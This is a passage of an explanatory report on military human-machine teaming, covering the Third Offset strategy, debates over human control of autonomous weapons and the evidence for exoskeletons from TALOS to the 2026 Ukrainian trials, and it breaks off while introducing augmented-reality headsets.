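# Human-machine teaming in fast military operations, from the Third Offset to 2026

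## The Third Offset's plan for people and machines

Human-machine teaming means any arrangement in which people and machines share a military task. Examples include a pilot reading merged sensor data on a helmet visor, a helicopter crew steering a drone, and an operator watching an air-defence battery fire by itself. Armed forces have worked in such ways for decades. Between 2014 and 2017, officials at the US Department of Defense turned the practice into a strategy, which they called the Third Offset Strategy. They argued that Russia and China had nearly caught up with American weapons, and that the United States could stay ahead by pairing its people with artificial intelligence (AI) and with machines able to act on their own.

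Its main advocate was Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel who served as deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking post, from May 2014 to July 2017, according to *Robert Work*, a profile by the defence industry association NDIA. Work set out the plan in several speeches and interviews, and later in a book chapter. His wording varied slightly between them, and some of the differences matter.

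### What an offset strategy is

An offset strategy counters an opponent's strength with a different kind of strength. Hasik (2018) describes a plan to "diminish or balance adversaries' known advantages with asymmetric alternatives". Work liked to say that the United States does not try to match a great power tank for tank.

It had done this twice during the Cold War. In the 1950s Soviet forces outnumbered NATO's along the inner German border, and the United States made up the difference with small battlefield nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal was as strong as the American one, so a threat to start a nuclear exchange over Germany had become hard to believe. A Pentagon study that began in 1973 suggested using conventional weapons that could hit their targets almost exactly. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, credited a 1977 demonstration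 of that technology, Assault Breaker, with convincing Soviet generals that such weapons could stop an invasion as effectively as battlefield nuclear weapons. "We know it works", he said of the method. But Work was an advocate of the method, and it is hard to prove that deterrence is the reason a war did not happen.

Work said he wanted a third offset because at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided munitions (missiles, bombs and shells that steer to their targets), and because the Pentagon had spent fourteen years focused on fighting insurgents and terrorists. He pointed to eastern Ukraine, where commanders had told the Americans that they came under artillery fire within minutes of switching on a radio. He thought the hardest problem would be crossing an ocean into a region where the opponent's missiles were as dense, accurate and long-ranged as America's,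 and then fighting there under constant cyber attack and jamming.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort in November 2014. Its direction came from several internal reviews, including a summer study on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. The board's members believed that AI had reached an inflection point but said they could not prove it, a caveat Work repeated in public more than once.

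### The five building blocks

Work's fullest list comes from his December 2015 speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank he had once run.

He began with learning machines, meaning software that finds patterns in data too large or too fast for people. His example was a pair of electronic-warfare programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. When an EA-18 jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, its crew used to carry the recording home, and engineers might produce a countermeasure some time later. The new software would work out a response during the same flight. He also cited Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defence, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and holds fire on those heading for open ground. (Iron Dome fits the heading loosely. Predicting an impact point takes ballistics more than learning.)

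Work used "human-machine collaboration" to mean machines helping a person decide by sorting data and proposing options. His most frequent example was the F-35 fighter's helmet, which shows the pilot a single picture drawn from sensors all around the aircraft.

Assisted human operations meant equipment that a person wears or carries to perform better. He compared it to a car that chimes when it drifts out of its lane. Infantry would get wearable electronics, combat apps, heads-up displays and "perhaps exoskeletons". He insisted on the word "assisted". He said rivals were pursuing "enhanced" human operations, and the United States had yet to decide whether it was comfortable doing the same.

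In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed systems fight together, so the machine acts as well as advises. The Army already flew Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones, and the Navy was pairing its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. Work wanted to go further and have one mission commander direct a whole swarm.

The last block was network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, built to keep working under jamming and cyber attack. Work's modest example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which engineers were adapting to navigate without GPS. Later in the same speech he shortened the label to "autonomous weapons", as he had a month earlier, according to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. Most of the debate over these weapons concerns the difference between the two terms, since a semi-autonomous weapon normally strikes only what a person has chosen, while an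 autonomous one may choose its own targets.

Work used a story about a missile attack to show how the blocks would work together. A force fires seven missiles at a group of ships. One flies high, records how the ships defend themselves, and detects something that is not in its library. It sends this over the network to a learning machine, which proposes a change. The mission commander, the only person in this chain, considers the proposal and adjusts the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. Work conceded that there was "a lot of skepticism" inside the department about whether anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

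### Why a faster cycle should win

Breaking Defense (2016) reported that Work spoke about command and control for over an hour at an Air Force Association conference in September 2016 and did not mention drones. He focused on command and control because he hoped to gain an advantage from the battle network, the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that a force uses to find, choose and strike targets.

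Work used Britain's air defences in 1940 to explain the term in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in spring 2016. Radar and human lookouts made up the sensor grid. The command grid consisted of underground command posts, where staff received reports from the sensor grid by telephone and decided where to mass the fighters. Spitfires, Hurricanes, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons formed what he called the effects grid, the part that acts on the enemy. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he added a grid for logistics and support, and said that Russia and China could now assemble such networks across a whole theatre of war.

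If both sides have such a network, it matters which side runs it faster. The standard terms come from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist, who described combat as a contest between decision cycles. In each cycle, called an OODA loop after the initials of its stages, a side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, and then begins again. Tempo is the rate at which a force completes these cycles relative to its opponent. Suppose one force needs thirty minutes to get from a sighting to a strike, and the other needs ten. By the time the slower force strikes, its information is half an hour old, and the faster force has struck three times, each time changing the situation the slower one was trying to understand. Soldiers call this getting inside the opponent's loop.

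AI was to shorten every part of the cycle. In *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work describes sensors that recognise objects on board, without needing to send raw data to a processing centre. Software would pick out patterns for intelligence analysts. Decision aids would draft courses of action (plans for which forces do what, when and by which route) for the commander to review. Weapons would coordinate their attacks and send information about enemy defences to the next salvo. Work called the result algorithmic warfare. In September 2016, he said it would "change the human OODA loop" permanently, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *restoring the asymmetry*.

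The chapter hypothesizes that the first competitor to demonstrate algorithmic warfare "may gain a decisive edge". Work's circle provisionally defined machine intelligence as a programmed ability to make faster decisions "as well as, or better than, humans". They did not expect machines to be always right, but reasoned that so long as machines did no worse than people, the added speed would be pure gain. That holds if machine errors resemble human ones. But a thousand copies of one program can all make the same mistake within a second, whereas people make different mistakes, and an average error rate does not show this difference. Faster decisions also help little when something else limits the pace, such as fuel or a missile's flight time. Work knew this, and told Eliason that the aim was "not just" to decide faster but to achieve effects on the battlefield faster.

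Brent Sadler, a Navy captain who supported the strategy, raised a more awkward difficulty. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler 2016) puts speed first among the strategy's benefits. Staying inside an adversary's loop, he wrote, requires machines that engage targets at increasing speed, "which diminishes direct human control". He also saw a threat to human control in its dependence on communications. An enemy will attack those communications, and the obvious remedy is a machine that needs them less. Work promised a faster cycle with a person at its centre, but on Sadler's account, the faster the cycle becomes, the less control that person can keep.

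### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much of a decision a person keeps. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action before the machine takes it, on the loop if they can only stop an action the machine has already begun, and out of the loop if they can do neither in time.

An operator is on the loop only if she can intervene in time. With a veto button and twenty seconds to use it, she is on the loop, but with half a second she is out of it, even though the equipment and the rules are the same. A person's position on the scale therefore depends on the situation as much as on the system, and a faster opponent can change it without anyone in Washington deciding to.

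An F-35 pilot who looks at a merged picture and chooses to shoot is in the loop. The mission commander who retunes the second missile salvo is in the loop for that change, but out of the loop for what the missiles do in their last seconds. According to Work, Iron Dome "essentially takes over", so its crew is on the loop at best.

One arrangement fits the scale badly. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, Work told reporters after the 2015 Reagan forum about a conversation with Paul Kaminski, a former Pentagon acquisition chief. Kaminski had imagined a pilot with four uncrewed wingmen and a set of knobs for giving them standing orders. One order was to scan a sector and fire at anything that did not return a friendly identification signal. A pilot who gives that order has in a sense decided to kill, but has done so in advance, and about a category of aircraft instead of a particular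 one. Many real systems work like this, and asking whether a human is "in the loop" tends to hide when that human decided and how much he knew at the time.

### The argument from chess

Work argued that keeping the person makes a force better, not just more acceptable. He drew this argument from chess and gave it in almost every speech. Its steps are as follows.

1. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so a machine alone can beat the best human alone.
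2. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a $20,000 tournament against a field that included grandmasters and supercomputers.
3. Therefore a person and a machine together beat either one alone.
4. War rewards the same mixture of calculation and judgement as chess.
5. Therefore a force that teams its people with machines will beat a force that simply automates.

The 2005 event was a freestyle chess tournament, in which entrants could use any mix of people and software. Players call such a pairing a centaur. The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. In his account, the strongest teams were often not led by the strongest chess players. These teams were good at running several programs, noticing where the results differed, and knowing which to trust. In War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War*, Adam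 Elkus traced the idea of human-machine teaming further back, to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider used battle planning as one of his examples of "man–computer symbiosis".

The second step is true but supports less than Work needed, because it rests on one tournament in which the grandmasters could use computers too. The amateurs' win mostly showed that one kind of human-machine team can beat another. Kasparov drew that lesson and credited the winners' process, meaning how they questioned and cross-checked their machines. Sadler kept this qualification when he wrote that a person with computers and "superior processes" can prevail, but Work generally dropped it. In London in September 2015, Work went further and said that 70 percent of the time a person and machine together would "routinely beat" both people and machines alone. Defense News' *human machine collaboration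 could be key to offset strategy* (2015) reports the claim without a source for the number, and it is unclear what "routinely" means alongside "70 percent of the time."

The third step is also weaker now. A person can improve on a chess engine only by catching its errors, and engines have become so strong that people can see hardly any. Cowen wrote as early as November 2013 that the turning point in freestyle chess might be approaching. Nearly all top games in correspondence chess, which allows engines, now end in draws, so a skilled human partner has very little room to show an advantage. Work's own favourite sign of progress in 2016, AlphaGo, also played without a human partner. He cited it in Brussels, just after the Google program had beaten a grandmaster at the board game Go in four games out of five. The centaur's advantage in chess seems to have lasted only while engines were strong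 enough to help a person but still made errors that a person could catch.

Much therefore depends on the fourth step and on how closely war resembles chess. In chess the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program has the exact position, whereas commanders work from partial reports, some of which the enemy has planted. Proponents used this difference to support their case. Work said at the Reagan forum that automated systems use "algorithms based on old data", while a thinking adversary changes strategy all the time. If so, people should keep their value in war long after they have lost it in chess, because war keeps producing situations that no one has trained a machine on. This argument is reasonable and stronger than the one based on the chess tournament, but it is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

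Freestyle chess also differs from war in ways that make teaming easier. A freestyle player has time to ask the engine a question, compare lines and think the answer over, while the plan's purpose was to take that time out of war. The player also finds out within hours whether trusting the machine was wise, and learns over many games when to overrule it, but an officer may see only a few real engagements in a career. Biggs and Lee (2018), in *The Role of the Human Operator in the Third Offset Strategy*, take centaur chess as a model for future command equipment, but warn that the result can depend entirely on the specific machine and person. They name trust as the greatest challenge. Their example is a pilot who becomes disoriented in the dark and believes his own eyes over correct instruments, so that having a person in the loop makes the outcome worse.

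### Decisions that Work would hand over

Work did not think the centaur applied everywhere. He told Eliason that the United States would have to rely on machines in cyber warfare, electronic warfare and "probably missile defense", because these attacks come too fast for people to react. In Brussels he described sixty missiles coming in at once, which no human could sort out. "The human will make the decision, but the machine protects", he said, presumably meaning that a person decides to switch the system on and the machine does the rest.

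Outside those areas Work drew a firm line. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision", he said at a Washington Post event that the NZ Herald reported. He relied on two principles, though not always together. The first is that machines may act where people are too slow, and the second is that machines may defend but people decide on attacks. Missile defence satisfies both. If an attacker's decisions also come to depend on fractions of a second, however, the first principle allows delegation and the second forbids it, and Work offered no rule for choosing between them. He told Eliason that human beings "will always be making those decisions", and then that people thirty years on would "need to check in and see how this goes".

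Work himself raised the hardest version of the problem when he said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" (*No plans for killer US military robots... yet*, 2016). He had grounds to expect one, because the Soviet Union had conceived its battle networks as fully automatic, and Russia's chief of general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had predicted robotic units that could operate independently. Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments drift towards full automation because they see their own people as the weak link, and that American teams of people and machines would beat them.

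*Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Hurst, 2016) reports that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, warned in August 2016 that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its adversaries let their robots fire without it. He worried that Work was too optimistic about people and machines together beating robots that had no oversight. Army leaders answered that robots without a human in the loop would shoot civilians, a serious concern that did not address Kendall's question of who would win. The chess tournament was the main public evidence for Work's view, and the Pentagon kept its own evidence, the results of more than 250 wargames, in a classified repository.

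### Rivals who copy

The other standing objection was that any American lead might not last, because rivals could copy the new technology even sooner than they had copied precision weapons. In the 1970s governments owned the important technology, and American planners correctly judged that the Soviet Union could not follow them into microelectronics. But AI comes largely from commercial companies, and anyone can buy or imitate it. Sadler described Russia and China as "fast followers" that had reached near-parity in precision weapons by stealing and copying, and so avoided most of the development costs.

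Work accepted most of this. He did not expect a forty-year advantage, and he called the contest a temporal one, in which the United States had to be a "fast leader" with others "chasing our exhaust". In his chapter, he writes that the department should always be working on "the offset after next". His position is coherent, but it aims for far less than the earlier offsets delivered, and it assumes that the department can sustain that pace.

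Paul Scharre, then a researcher at CNAS who had collaborated with Work on these ideas, gave a second reply. He told Breaking Defense that software can be "copied and replicated infinitely", while better people, training, doctrine and experimentation are "really hard to replicate". Work liked to cite the 1920s and 1930s, when all the great powers had tanks, aircraft and radios but used them very differently. Breaking Defense illustrated his point with the France of 1940, which had more and better-armoured tanks than Germany but had not thought of using them for rapid manoeuvre, and so had not put radios in them. Scharre weakened his own case, however, by warning that if people were America's main advantage, its institutions were its main disadvantage, with a bureaucracy that "moves at a glacial pace".

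Work's boldest reply was that an authoritarian army that copied such networks would have to trust its junior officers with initiative to use them well, and that in time both the army and the society behind it would grow less dangerous. But he also predicted that authoritarian governments would automate because they distrust their own people. Such a government could copy the machines without trusting its junior officers, and so never face the pressure to reform. The two predictions cannot both hold for the same country, and there was no evidence for the optimistic one. In November 2021, when Work was advising an AI company, *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (Axios, 2021) described the American lead in AI as much narrower than the one the country had long held in military technology.

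### After 2017

The Third Offset's funding had always been small by Pentagon standards. Sadler counted $18 billion over five years in the 2017 budget proposal, including $3 billion for teaming people with machines. In early 2017, Work cited about $25 billion over three fiscal years, so they were evidently counting different things. Most of the money went to demonstrations and experiments. Work had said from the start that the effort would succeed only if it passed from one administration to the next.

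He left office in July 2017. That September the new defense secretary, Jim Mattis, gave the department three lines of effort, as Pellerin (2017) reported in *Mattis*: a more lethal force, stronger international partnerships and reformed business practices. None of them included the name "Third Offset". The term continued to appear in professional journals for a time. In 2018 Biggs and Lee still described it as a common topic in defence circles, but they thought the question of what the strategy should be still needed an answer, four years after Hagel's announcement.

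The Third Offset's ideas spread further than its name. A paper from CNAS (December 2020) proposed "human-machine collaborative battle networks" as the core of a new concept for how all the American services should fight together, to replace one from the 1980s. Work became vice chairman of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president. The Pentagon's Silicon Valley outpost, which began as an experiment in 2015, stayed open and dropped "experimental" from its name in 2018. Work's chapter also lists two projects among the strategy's near-term efforts: Sea Hunter, an uncrewed Navy ship, and Project Maven, software for analysing drone video, which continued long after the strategy ended.

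## Exoskeletons from the TALOS suit to tests in Ukraine

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which trains and equips the country's commando units, had spent two years trying to build an exoskeleton when Work added "perhaps exoskeletons" to his list of equipment for soldiers in December 2015. An exoskeleton is a frame or suit that a person wears to support the body or add force to its movements. SOCOM wanted one that would also carry armour, sensors and a display, and it gave up in 2019. The exoskeletons that armed forces were testing and buying in 2026 do much less, and most of them help a person lift or walk.

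### How an exoskeleton works

A passive exoskeleton has no motor or battery. It moves a load from one part of the body to another, or stores energy in a spring or elastic band when the wearer bends and releases it when he straightens up. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine tests Gyurza-1 exoskeleton to turn soldiers into load-carrying powerhouses* describes a passive device that weighs under two kilograms. Its rigid back plate transfers weight from the upper body to the pelvis and legs, for loads of up to 70 kilograms. This reduces the strain on the spine, but the legs still carry the full weight.

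A powered exoskeleton adds energy, so it needs sensors, a controller, an actuator (the motor or other part that produces the force) and a battery. The ankle device in *Autonomous exoskeleton reduces metabolic cost of human walking during load carriage* has a typical layout, with a switch at each foot, a winch on each shin, and a pair of controllers and batteries at the waist. In a device of this kind, the switch registers when the foot lands, and the controller uses the rhythm of the landings to estimate how far through the step the wearer is. As the calf muscle begins to push the body forward, the winch also pulls, adding torque (turning force) at the ankle. It then goes slack so that the leg can swing freely.

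The hard part of designing an exosuit is timing its assistance. DARPA, which funded a series of soft suits in the 2010s, wanted the right force to reach the right joint at the right moment, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. A late push works against the wearer. In Scientific American's *An Innovative Robotic Exosuit Boosts both Walking and Running*, Pons, an outside researcher, said a suit should ideally detect a movement before the wearer makes it, and he suggested reading the intention from nerve signals. Steady walking is easy to predict because each step resembles the last, but the controller has very little information for predicting when a soldier will suddenly drop behind a wall.

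Software has improved since then. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': AI-driven exoskeleton lightens your load, elevates performance* describes a 2024 controller that learned to adapt its help across walking, running and climbing stairs, without engineers writing separate rules for each. All three are regular, repeated movements, but fighting also includes many irregular ones.

### The energy test

A powered exoskeleton is worth wearing for endurance only if it saves the wearer more effort than its own weight costs:

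net saving = effort the device supplies − extra effort of carrying the device

Researchers usually measure effort as metabolic cost, the energy a person burns, which they calculate from the gases in the person's breath. The fair comparison is between wearing the working device and wearing no device. Comparing it with the same device switched off overstates its benefit, because a switched-off exoskeleton is just extra weight. Popular Science's *Power-multiplying exoskeletons are slimming down for use on the battlefield* reports that people used to one powered boot said their legs briefly felt like lead when it was turned off. That sensation is little evidence that they were better off with the powered boot than in ordinary boots.

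A soft suit from Harvard University saves a walker more energy than it takes to carry. Harvard SEAS's *Suit up with a robot to walk AND run more easily* reports that the suit cut the metabolic cost of walking by 9.3 percent and of running by 4 percent. The suit weighs 11 pounds, and even with that weight counted, the effect for a walker was like being 16.3 pounds lighter, according to Scientific American.

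Suppose someone burns 300 kilocalories in an hour's walk without the suit. The working suit reduces this to about 272, a saving of 28, or 9 percent. If effort rises in proportion to weight, carrying the suit takes about 19 kilocalories, so the motors must be supplying about 47. When the battery runs out, the wearer loses that help but still carries the weight, and so burns about 319 kilocalories, 6 percent more than without the suit.

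The position of the weight also matters. Motors placed near the joints they drive add weight to the legs, which have to speed it up and slow it down at every step. The ankle device weighs just under four kilograms, with more than half of that on the feet and shins, but it still reduced the energy needed to walk with a load.

Earlier military exoskeletons were much heavier. BLEEX, a powered suit that the University of California, Berkeley, developed with DARPA money, used hydraulics and transferred its own weight through its joints to the ground. It ran at five kilowatts and was loud and slow. "Imagine a lawnmower on your back", an engineer says in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Walk This Way*. Lockheed Martin's HULC weighed 85 pounds and restricted the wearer's movement, according to Warrior Maven's *Army tests new super soldier exoskeleton*. Engineers said its lighter successor, FORTIS,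 cut the energy needed for a task by nine percent. This is close to what Harvard measured and suggests that a good device will give a gain of about that size, which is useful over a long day but far from superhuman.

### What SOCOM wanted from TALOS

In 2013 SOCOM, aiming for superhuman abilities, launched the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS), which the press soon called the Iron Man suit. Laser Wars traces the idea to Robert Heinlein's 1959 novel *Starship Troopers* and notes that within two years of the book the Pentagon was asking industry for a "servo-soldier".

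TALOS began with the narrow problem of keeping the first person through a door alive. James Smith, SOCOM's head of acquisition, told an industry conference that his team had assumed body armour would not improve, so better protection meant more armour (The Washington Times, 2019). They reasoned that a person could not carry that much armour without an exoskeleton, and that the weight would require a powered one.

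The aims then grew. USSOCOM's briefing slides, *Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit*, list a base layer, an exoskeleton, actuators, armour, visual augmentation, communications and a power supply, with a first prototype due in 2018. The command wanted "super-human performance", which sounds much more like the "enhanced" operations that Work attributed to rivals than the "assisted" ones he was proposing. The suit was supposed to speed up decisions as well as protect the body, since the slides also call for a display that would merge sensor and intelligence data and for a shorter time to engage a target.

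The first power estimate was five kilowatts for twelve hours. Colonel Alex MacCalman, who directed the task force, said this would have taken 600 pounds of lithium-ion batteries. According to Provaznik and Mittal (2017), in *DOD Acquisition Structures for a Dynamic World*, the energy such batteries hold per pound normally improves by 6 to 10 percent a year. Five years of that would still have left the operator with roughly 370 to 450 pounds, so SOCOM had to reduce the demand for power. Officials said that battery weight fell dramatically over the life of the project.

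The requirements also conflicted with each other. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, describes a spiral in which more protection adds weight, more electronics need more power, and a bigger battery adds weight again. When SOCOM missed the deadline for a working prototype, it similarly blamed "complex subsystem interdependencies" (Keller, 2019, *SOCOM's Iron Man suit is officially dead*). In February 2019 a spokesman said that the prototype was "not currently suitable for operation in a close combat environment" and that SOCOM had no intention of fielding it. The project had taken five years and cost at least $80 million.

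Slow procurement, a common explanation for such failures, fits TALOS poorly, because SOCOM ran the project itself instead of handing it to a large defence company, and put commandos, engineers and contracting officers in one team. Provaznik and Mittal, writing from the US Military Academy sixteen months before the verdict, praised this arrangement for letting the team adopt new technology and change its requirements as it went. This probably did help, but the team still had to make the armour, motors and batteries work together on one wearer.

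Smith's starting assumption that armour would not improve also proved wrong. Task & Purpose's *SOCOM’s ‘Iron Man’ suit may be dead* reports that polyethylene armour from the project protects 44 percent of the body against small-arms fire, compared with 19 percent for standard infantry armour, and weighs about three pounds less. Commandos therefore had much less need of a machine to carry their armour, so TALOS had helped to remove the reason for building its own suit.

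### From armour to information

SOCOM kept ten of the subsystems for further testing, including the armour, a gyroscopic mount that steadies a rifle, better night vision, and knee and ankle braces, the only parts of the exoskeleton that remained. The task force turned to the "hyper-enabled operator", a commando whose advantage comes from better information.

A SOCOM spokesman, Tim Hawkins, told Task & Purpose that the new concept would help operators "make better decisions faster". Software would sort raw data, improved communications would deliver it, and an interface would present it in a usable form. This is almost exactly what Work meant by human-machine collaboration. Hawkins linked the change to the Pentagon's shift from fighting insurgents to competing with large states. He said a suit of armour is useful for kicking down doors, while the hyper-enabled operator would gather information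 from allies and shape events before any fighting began.

That is a reasonable account of why the priorities changed, but it is also convenient for officials whose suit did not work and who called the project a success because of what they had learned. Failure to meet the new aim would also be harder to see. Anyone can tell when a suit is too heavy to fight in, but judging whether decisions have improved requires a definition and a test, and the officials offered neither in their public statements in 2019. More information does not automatically lead to better decisions either, because the operator has to attend to it while watching for people who may shoot at him.

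### Devices for lifting and walking

The Cove argued that exoskeletons had a better future in support work than in combat. In combat, soldiers must be able to put a tourniquet on a wounded comrade's limb inside the suit, and a heavy suit is dangerous near water. On a raid short enough to avoid these problems, a commando has less need of help with fatigue. Cargo handlers lift similar things in similar ways all day, close to a charger and a place to take the device off.

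Recent orders follow this pattern. Vanderbilt University's *Royal Australian Air Force rolls out hundreds of exosuits* (2024) reports that, after trials in 2023, the air force ordered 470 more suits from HeroWear, a company that grew out of the university's research. In December 2026, the German armed forces invited bids for up to 2,000 commercial devices for the lower back and 500 for the shoulders, neck and arms, according to Militarnyi's *German Army to Adopt Exoskeletons* (2026). German soldiers had been trying such equipment since 2022 for loads of up to 40 kilograms, and an engineer regiment had tested prototypes while setting up a temporary fuel depot. The regiment judged the prototypes favourably, but an order shows only that the buyer expects a benefit, not how large it is.

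The evidence for many of these devices comes from users' reports. More than 100 American soldiers at three bases tried SABER, a soft suit for lifting, and reported less back strain and more endurance, according to the U.S. Army's *Army, academia collaborate on exoskeleton to reduce Soldier injuries*. That many similar reports are some evidence, and comfort matters because people may refuse to wear an uncomfortable device. But the soldiers knew when they were wearing the suit and what it was for, so their reports cannot separate the suit's effect from that of their expectations.

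The US Air Force has tested Forge, a Roam Robotics exoskeleton that consists of leg braces and a backpack and uses air bladders instead of electric motors. In January 2026, DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported a trial with cargo handlers and aircraft maintainers of the 386th Air Expeditionary Wing. "Early results" showed productivity gains of "up to 40%". The report does not give the number of participants, a comparison group or a definition of productivity, and "up to" means that 40 percent was the best result, not the typical one. One airman said he felt significantly better at the end of the day, and added that the device was "not meant to give you super strength".

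Air Force Reserve Command's *Exoskeleton to enhance safety, retention for aerial porters, others* describes an earlier and more dramatic demonstration, in which two people wearing Forge moved a pallet of about 3,500 pounds, which normally takes four or five people. The article doesn't mention the same two people trying it without Forge, which would have been the obvious control. Anthony Ligouri, an engineer at the Air Force Research Laboratory, was more careful, telling DVIDS that many earlier military exoskeletons had "overpromised and underperformed" or had lacked a formal requirement. His team studied which Air Force jobs would gain most from the device, chose air transport, and then adapted Forge to it.

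### The artillery trial near Pokrovsk

In March 2026, Ukraine's 147th Artillery Brigade began testing powered exoskeletons near Pokrovsk, on the eastern front, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Armed Forces begin testing first exoskeletons on front line*. Its gunners carry 15 to 30 shells a day, each weighing around 50 kilograms, for a total of 750 to 1,500 kilograms. Interia's *Ukraińscy żołnierze mają egzoszkielety i używają ich na froncie* reports that the device wraps around the waist and thighs, and that actuators at the hips do some of the legs' work. It weighs about two kilograms and folds into a briefcase-sized case.

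The 7th Air Assault Corps, to which the brigade belongs, announced the trial in a video whose main figure was a 30 percent reduction in the load on the leg muscles. BGR's *Ukraine's Military Is Testing Exoskeletons* misreported this as a 30 percent reduction in the load a soldier carries. That is very unlikely to be true, because a motor at the hip does not make the shell in a gunner's arms lighter for his hands or back. A 30 percent drop in the work of some leg muscles also does not mean a 30 percent drop in the energy the whole body uses.

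Popular Science's *Ukraine’s military brings exoskeletons to the front line* reports that the device may help soldiers run at 12 miles an hour for up to 10 miles. Ten miles at that speed would take 50 minutes, a good time for a trained runner without military gear. BGR more believably gives the figures separately, as a top speed of 12 miles an hour and a range of 10 miles on one charge.

Colonel Vitalii Serdiuk, the corps's head of artillery, said that, according to test results, the gunners tired less, worked faster and stayed effective for longer. Public accounts do not include those results, and it is unclear from them whether the crews also loaded shells without the device for comparison. This was still a rare trial under combat conditions, which can reveal problems with mud, cold and charging that would not show up in a laboratory.

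Officials in the video identified the device as a product of Hypershell, which sells exoskeletons to hikers from about $800. The company did not deny this, but told Popular Science that it does not sell for military use and rejects "any use that causes harm". The gunners were apparently using a consumer product, much as Ukrainian forces had earlier flown hobby drones. The maker had not designed the exoskeleton for lifting shells, and the public accounts do not explain how the brigade got it.

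Edgerun, a start-up, wants military customers. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says*, describes its hip-mounted device as helping troops walk longer distances by "pushing you forward like an e-bike". It has the same basic design as the Pokrovsk device but is for marching instead of loading. The company's chief executive said in December 2026 that sales were close, which is evidence of the company's hopes more than of what the device can do.

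### Fatigue and judgement

An exoskeleton's controller sets the timing and force of each push, while the wearer decides where to go, what to lift and whether to shoot. She cannot approve each push because it would then come too late, so by the usual definitions she is at best on the loop, with an off switch. This causes little concern because the machine controls so little. It helps with a movement she has already begun, and the likely result of an error is a stumble.

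The device can speed up action, the last stage of the OODA loop, if it really helps a gun crew load faster or keep up its pace for longer. It could improve the earlier stages only by reducing fatigue, so that the wearer notices more and judges better. This is plausible because long exertion can dull attention, but the US Army's own researchers were cautious about it when they tested DARPA's soft suits. In U.S. Army's *Prototype exoskeleton suit would improve Soldiers' physical, mental performance*, Angela Boynton of the Army Research Laboratory said her team was "hoping" that soldiers with a lighter physical burden could put more energy into mental tasks. The title's "would improve" is stronger than her statement. According to Conant, the researchers tested the same soldiers with and without the suit, a comparison missing from the accounts of Forge and Pokrovsk. But on attention, Boynton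 said only that there "may be some benefits".

The suit could also take up attention. In the U.S. Army's *Army study looks at how exoskeleton tech adapts to Soldiers*, researchers placed 128 electrodes on each participant's scalp and sensors on the leg muscles, then recorded brain and muscle activity as people learned to walk with an adaptive exoskeleton. Such recordings can help to show how hard the brain is working on walking, but not whether the person would make a better decision at the end of a march. To test that, researchers would have to compare the mistakes soldiers make in a realistic decision after the same long march with and without the suit.

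Even if fatigue harms judgement and an exoskeleton reduces fatigue, commanders can use the gain to get more work from soldiers instead of leaving them less tired. A soldier who saves nine percent of his effort can finish fresher, or he can carry more, walk farther and finish just as tired. The Air Force's 40 percent figure is a claim about output, and the more crews use the help to move extra cargo, the less it reduces their fatigue. Most of the people wearing these devices in 2026 were also loaders and cargo handlers. The officers who choose an artillery battery's targets do not usually carry its shells, so a fresher gun crew does not make those officers less tired.

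## Augmented reality headsets for soldiers

Between 2018 and 2025 the US Army developed a headset that displayed maps, targets and friendly positions over the wearer's view of the ground. It was meant to give ordinary infantry much the same help that SOCOM promised its hyper-enabled operator. The Army bought almost 10,000 headsets and then put them into storage. The idea was already more developed in the F-35 fighter, which Work gave as the best example of human-machine collaboration.

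Robert Work called the F-35 "a flying sensor computer" that gathers data, analyses it and displays it in the pilot's helmet (Pellerin, 2015). He conceded it could not turn as tightly as the older F-16, but was "absolutely confident" it would be a war winner because its pilot would make better decisions.

### From the cockpit to the street

An F-35 carries a radar, infrared cameras that cover every direction, and antennas that pick up other radars. The radar measures a target's distance well, the cameras measure its direction well, and the antennas can often help identify it. Fusion software works out which detections come from the same object and combines them into one track, with a single position and a probable identity. Sensors in the cockpit measure which way the pilot's helmet is pointing, and a projector draws a symbol on the visor where the target should be. The pilot then decides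 how to respond. This kind of integration is hard even in an aircraft. The F-35's original development programme ended in March 2024, over a decade late, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

An augmented reality (AR) display adds computer-drawn images to the wearer's view of the real world. In a typical see-through headset, a tiny projector sends light into a thin piece of glass in front of the eye, and the glass guides it sideways and releases it towards the pupil. Showing floating text this way is fairly easy, but keeping a marker on a particular doorway while the wearer walks and turns his head is much harder.

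To do that, the software needs to know where the doorway is, where the wearer is and which way his head is pointing. Errors in any of these move the marker, and so does the delay between a head movement and the redrawn image. For small errors, measured in degrees:

marker error ≈ direction error + (turning speed × delay) + 57 × (position error ÷ distance to target)

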